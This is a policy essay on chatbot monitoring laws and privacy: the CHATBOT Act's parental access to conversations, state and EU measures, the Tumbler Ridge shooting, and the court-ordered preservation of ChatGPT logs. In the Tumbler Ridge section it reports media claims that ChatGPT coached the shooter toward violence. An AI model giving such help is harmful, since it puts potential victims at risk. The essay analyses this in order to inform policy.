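The U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act*, introduced on 28 April 2026, is the clearest case of a measure that would let an outsider read conversations. If a provider knew that a user was under 13, it would have to require a family account controlled by a parent. The parent could see "a full record of the conversations and activity" and would get tools to analyse it "at scale".

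Under the bill, teenagers would need a parent's consent to open an account. The parent could choose a family account, with the same parental access to conversations, or only give consent. A teenager whose parent only consented would get the most protective settings, but the bill doesn't give that parent the record of conversations. The rules for family accounts don't mention telling the child that a parent is reading the conversations.

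The provider would have to alert parents when a child tried to get around controls such as a time limit, but not when a child wrote about suicide. To find that out, a parent would have to read the record or search it with the analysis tools.

The bill also lets parents limit how long a child's messages stay in the memory the chatbot uses to produce answers. That limit does not apply to the parent's record, which must still be stored somewhere, and the family account rules set no date for deleting it. A breach of a provider that followed these rules could therefore expose years of children's conversations.

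The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved the CHATBOT Act, according to its announcement, *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. By then the bill also required reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from showing minors obscene content or materially assisting suicide. A separate Senate bill to restrict chatbots for children passed its committee 22–0, according to eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls*.

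| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main monitoring duties | Would an outsider read conversations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law, with some duties already applying | Keep logs, monitor performance, report serious incidents | Only if an authority requests logs that contain them |
| California SB 53 | In force | Report incidents | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Report incidents | No |
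| Illinois SB 315 | Signed, with audits from 2028 | Undergo independent audits | Possibly, if an auditor asks for samples |
| California SB 243 | In force | Detect suicidal messages, report yearly totals | No |
| New Jersey A5607 | In an Assembly committee in mid-November | Assess risks monthly, give users their logs | No |
| CHATBOT Act | Sent to the full Senate by a committee | Give parents records and some alerts | Yes, if a parent chooses to |

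### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Supporters of these laws often cite deaths as a reason for them. ArcaMax reports that the CHATBOT Act followed testimony in Congress from parents whose children had died by suicide after online interactions, some of them with chatbots. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes Juliana, a girl in Colorado who started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year.

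The case that most directly concerns monitoring happened in Canada. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother, then five children and a teacher at a school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June. Its abuse detection had flagged the account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to the Associated Press's *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026).

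CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff considered telling the police at the time but decided that the activity didn't meet the company's threshold for a referral.

OpenAI later said the Tumbler Ridge shooter had evaded her ChatGPT ban with a second account, which the company found only after the police released her name (CFJC Today, *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*, 2026). CIPPIC, a Canadian internet policy clinic, writes that she used various accounts.

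OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police. The company also promised tighter safety measures and set up a direct channel to the police (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). The family of a girl who was seriously injured has sued OpenAI for negligence.

The detector worked in this case, at least the first time, so a duty to keep logs or detect violent content would not have changed OpenAI's decision in June 2025. Only a duty to alert the police at a lower threshold than OpenAI's might have changed it. None of the American measures in the table contains such a duty for an ordinary adult user. SB 53's 24-hour rule applies to critical safety incidents, which do not include a user's violent messages.

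Nobody can say whether a report would have prevented the shooting. The police would have had to find the messages serious enough to act on eight months before the attack. Judging a lower threshold for reporting would also require knowing how many other people OpenAI considered reporting who never hurt anyone. Dangerous ChatGPT users are rare, so most of the additional reports would probably concern harmless people, including novelists and frightened teenagers, as with message scanning.

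Canada's government had already introduced Bill C-34 in June. The bill would impose a duty to act responsibly on chatbot companies and require crisis protocols for cases of self-harm, suicide or violence, according to the Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs a Canadian AI safety group, said the bill's effectiveness would depend on the details. One very important detail for privacy is whether a protocol means showing the user a hotline number or calling the police.

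Pressure grew in September, when media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the Tumbler Ridge shooter. British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney promised action that autumn but did not make clear whether he meant C-34 or a new law (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

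If the reports are right, the chatbot's own answers were part of the danger. A provider can address that by making the model refuse, without telling anyone about the user.

### Who objects, and to what

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposes the CHATBOT Act. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) agrees that Congress should examine how minors use AI but calls the bill a one-size-fits-all mandate.

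The sponsors take the opposite view. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz, Curtis, Schiff Introduce New Bill Giving Parents Control* presents access to a child's conversations as one of several tools for parents, alongside limits on manipulative design and a ban on targeted advertising. Senator Ted Cruz argues that the right guardrails let children learn from AI without risking their safety, and Senator Brian Schatz calls the safeguards common sense.

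The sponsors have a good case for young children, since few people would object to a parent checking what a nine-year-old discusses with a chatbot. Their case is weaker for a 17-year-old who wants to ask about their sexuality, a pregnancy or violence at home, especially if the violent person is the parent with the account. The bill tries to limit other kinds of data collection. It doesn't require age verification, and companies may not use data they collect to comply for anything else.

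Although it is a privacy group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) supports New Jersey's A5607. It helped write the model bill and testified for A5607. EPIC's *New Jersey Wants “Accountable” Chatbots, But At What Privacy Cost?* takes its sceptical headline from the website Reclaim the Net, which the page links to. In the passage quoted on the page, EPIC defends strong liability, arguing that the major chatbot companies have repeatedly failed to put safety before profit. EPIC (2026) also welcomed a federal bill based on the same model, which two members of the House introduced in July.

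EPIC does object to some chatbot bills. It told Maryland's legislature that H.B. 952 was ineffective as drafted and likely to face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Among other changes, EPIC wanted the bill to add concrete protections for users and require providers to test their chatbots. EPIC complained that the bill did too little, while critics such as EFF worry about what a mandate would force on families.

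Business groups mostly object to the bills' scope. The Business Council of New York State argued that the state's bill on minors defined chatbots too broadly and would effectively ban young people from essential tools. In New Jersey, Assemblyman Paul Kanitra compared supporters of a bill there to cavemen trying to stomp out fire, then abstained from the vote. Beverly Brown Ruggia, who spoke for two consumer groups, responded to arguments for waiting by saying that the state can't rely on promises from technology executives. McQue reports that technology companies are also trying to write safety rules that exempt some of their key products.

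### How a lawsuit reached ChatGPT's logs

A court can use stored conversations as evidence even if no law required the company to keep them. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for using its articles to train models. The newspaper wanted to use ChatGPT's logs to show how often the chatbot reproduced its journalism, and it worried that users who had read articles this way would delete their chats.

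OpenAI normally removed a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered ChatGPT's free and ordinary paid accounts, as well as companies that used OpenAI's models through its API without a zero-retention agreement, but not ChatGPT Enterprise.

For several months, OpenAI kept conversations that users had deleted, even though those users had done nothing wrong and were not part of the lawsuit. OpenAI said it stored the data separately and let only a small legal and security team use it. Its duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to hold what it had already saved.

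The next dispute was over who could read the logs. The newspapers asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI proposed a sample of 20 million. OpenAI then objected to handing over the whole sample and wanted to search it and produce only the relevant chats. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to remove details that identified users and produce all 20 million conversations. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

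The sample covered December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order existed. It therefore came from chats that OpenAI had kept under its ordinary retention practices, which attracted less attention than the order, and not from chats that users had tried to delete in 2025.

The court did protect users. The sample was a small part of the total, OpenAI had to remove identifying details, and a protective order restricts how the newspapers' lawyers and experts may use the material. The newspapers also had a legitimate need, since they could hardly prove what was in the responses ChatGPT gives users without seeing some of them.

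But the LLM-Redactor tests showed that removing names has limits. If the lawyer in the earlier example had pasted the client's memo into a personal ChatGPT account, and the memo had been included in the sample, a reader might have worked out the planned purchase even without the names.

The model bill by Winters and colleagues tries to limit compelled disclosure by forbidding government entities from demanding chat logs without a wiretap warrant, which is harder to get than an ordinary subpoena. The official statement on New Jersey's version does not mention this rule. Even the model bill might not have blocked the New York Times's request for chat logs, because the request came from a private company, although a judge gave the order.

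### Zero retention and its exceptions

A zero-retention agreement was the best protection against the 2025 preservation order, because OpenAI had no stored text to preserve. Such agreements are mainly for business customers, and in 2026 they still allow safety monitoring.

OpenAI still keeps flagged images of apparent child sexual abuse and receives short safety alerts. Anthropic's 30-day storage rule covers its most capable models, so a company that promises its own clients zero retention might have to drop that promise or stop using those models.

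A safety flag can greatly extend how long a provider stores a consumer's chats. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic normally deleted chats within 30 days if the user had not agreed to their use in training. If a chat was flagged for breaking its rules, the company could keep it for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. Longer storage is sensible because investigators need to recognise people who return after a ban, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did. But wrongly flagged chats are also kept longer, and they tend to be about violence, sex or mental illness.

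A safety flag is sensitive even without the flagged text. An employer, an insurer or an opponent in a custody case could be interested in a score from seven years ago that marks somebody as a possible danger, and the score wouldn't show whether the person was writing a crime novel.

### The choices a mandate leaves open

Most of these laws and bills specify what a provider must achieve, but not how. The amount of privacy users lose then depends on four choices.

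A provider that inspects its own traffic adds no new reader, but the public has to trust its results. An independent auditor is more credible but may need access to the traffic. The model bill would also let a provider hire an outside inspection service, because its ban on selling chat logs doesn't cover disclosure to a company that processes the data on the provider's behalf. A law could require such a company to use encrypted or sealed checks where they work well enough, but a legislature shouldn't assume that they do, since SealCall failed to recognise what a user had permitted.

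The laws differ in how much information they require. California's suicide-prevention office needs only yearly totals, and an incident report under SB 53 needs only four short facts, while the CHATBOT Act calls for a full record for parents. An analysis by the California Assembly describes a bill with an "ephemeral mode", which makes the operator permanently delete a conversation within 48 hours. Deletion would leave little for a thief to steal or a court to obtain, but it would also make it harder for a family to prove what a chatbot had told their child.

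Logs created for safety are usually available for other purposes unless a law prohibits it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) found that state proposals range from data minimisation and encryption to bans on selling chat logs. Such rules restrict the company that holds the logs, but they don't by themselves stop a prosecutor, a divorce lawyer or a newspaper with a court order from obtaining them. A legislature that wants to prevent this has to write that into the law.

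*Liability for a breach.* New Jersey's bill would require a security programme suited to the amount and sensitivity of the data. A provider would face a civil penalty of $5,000 for each violation, and users harmed by certain violations could claim at least that much. The model bill defines a provider as anyone who creates, distributes or makes available a chatbot, and an outside scanner does none of these. If a scanner lost the lawyer's memo, the law firm might have to pursue the AI provider, which had chosen the scanner, or rely on whatever terms those two companies had agreed for a client neither had dealt with.
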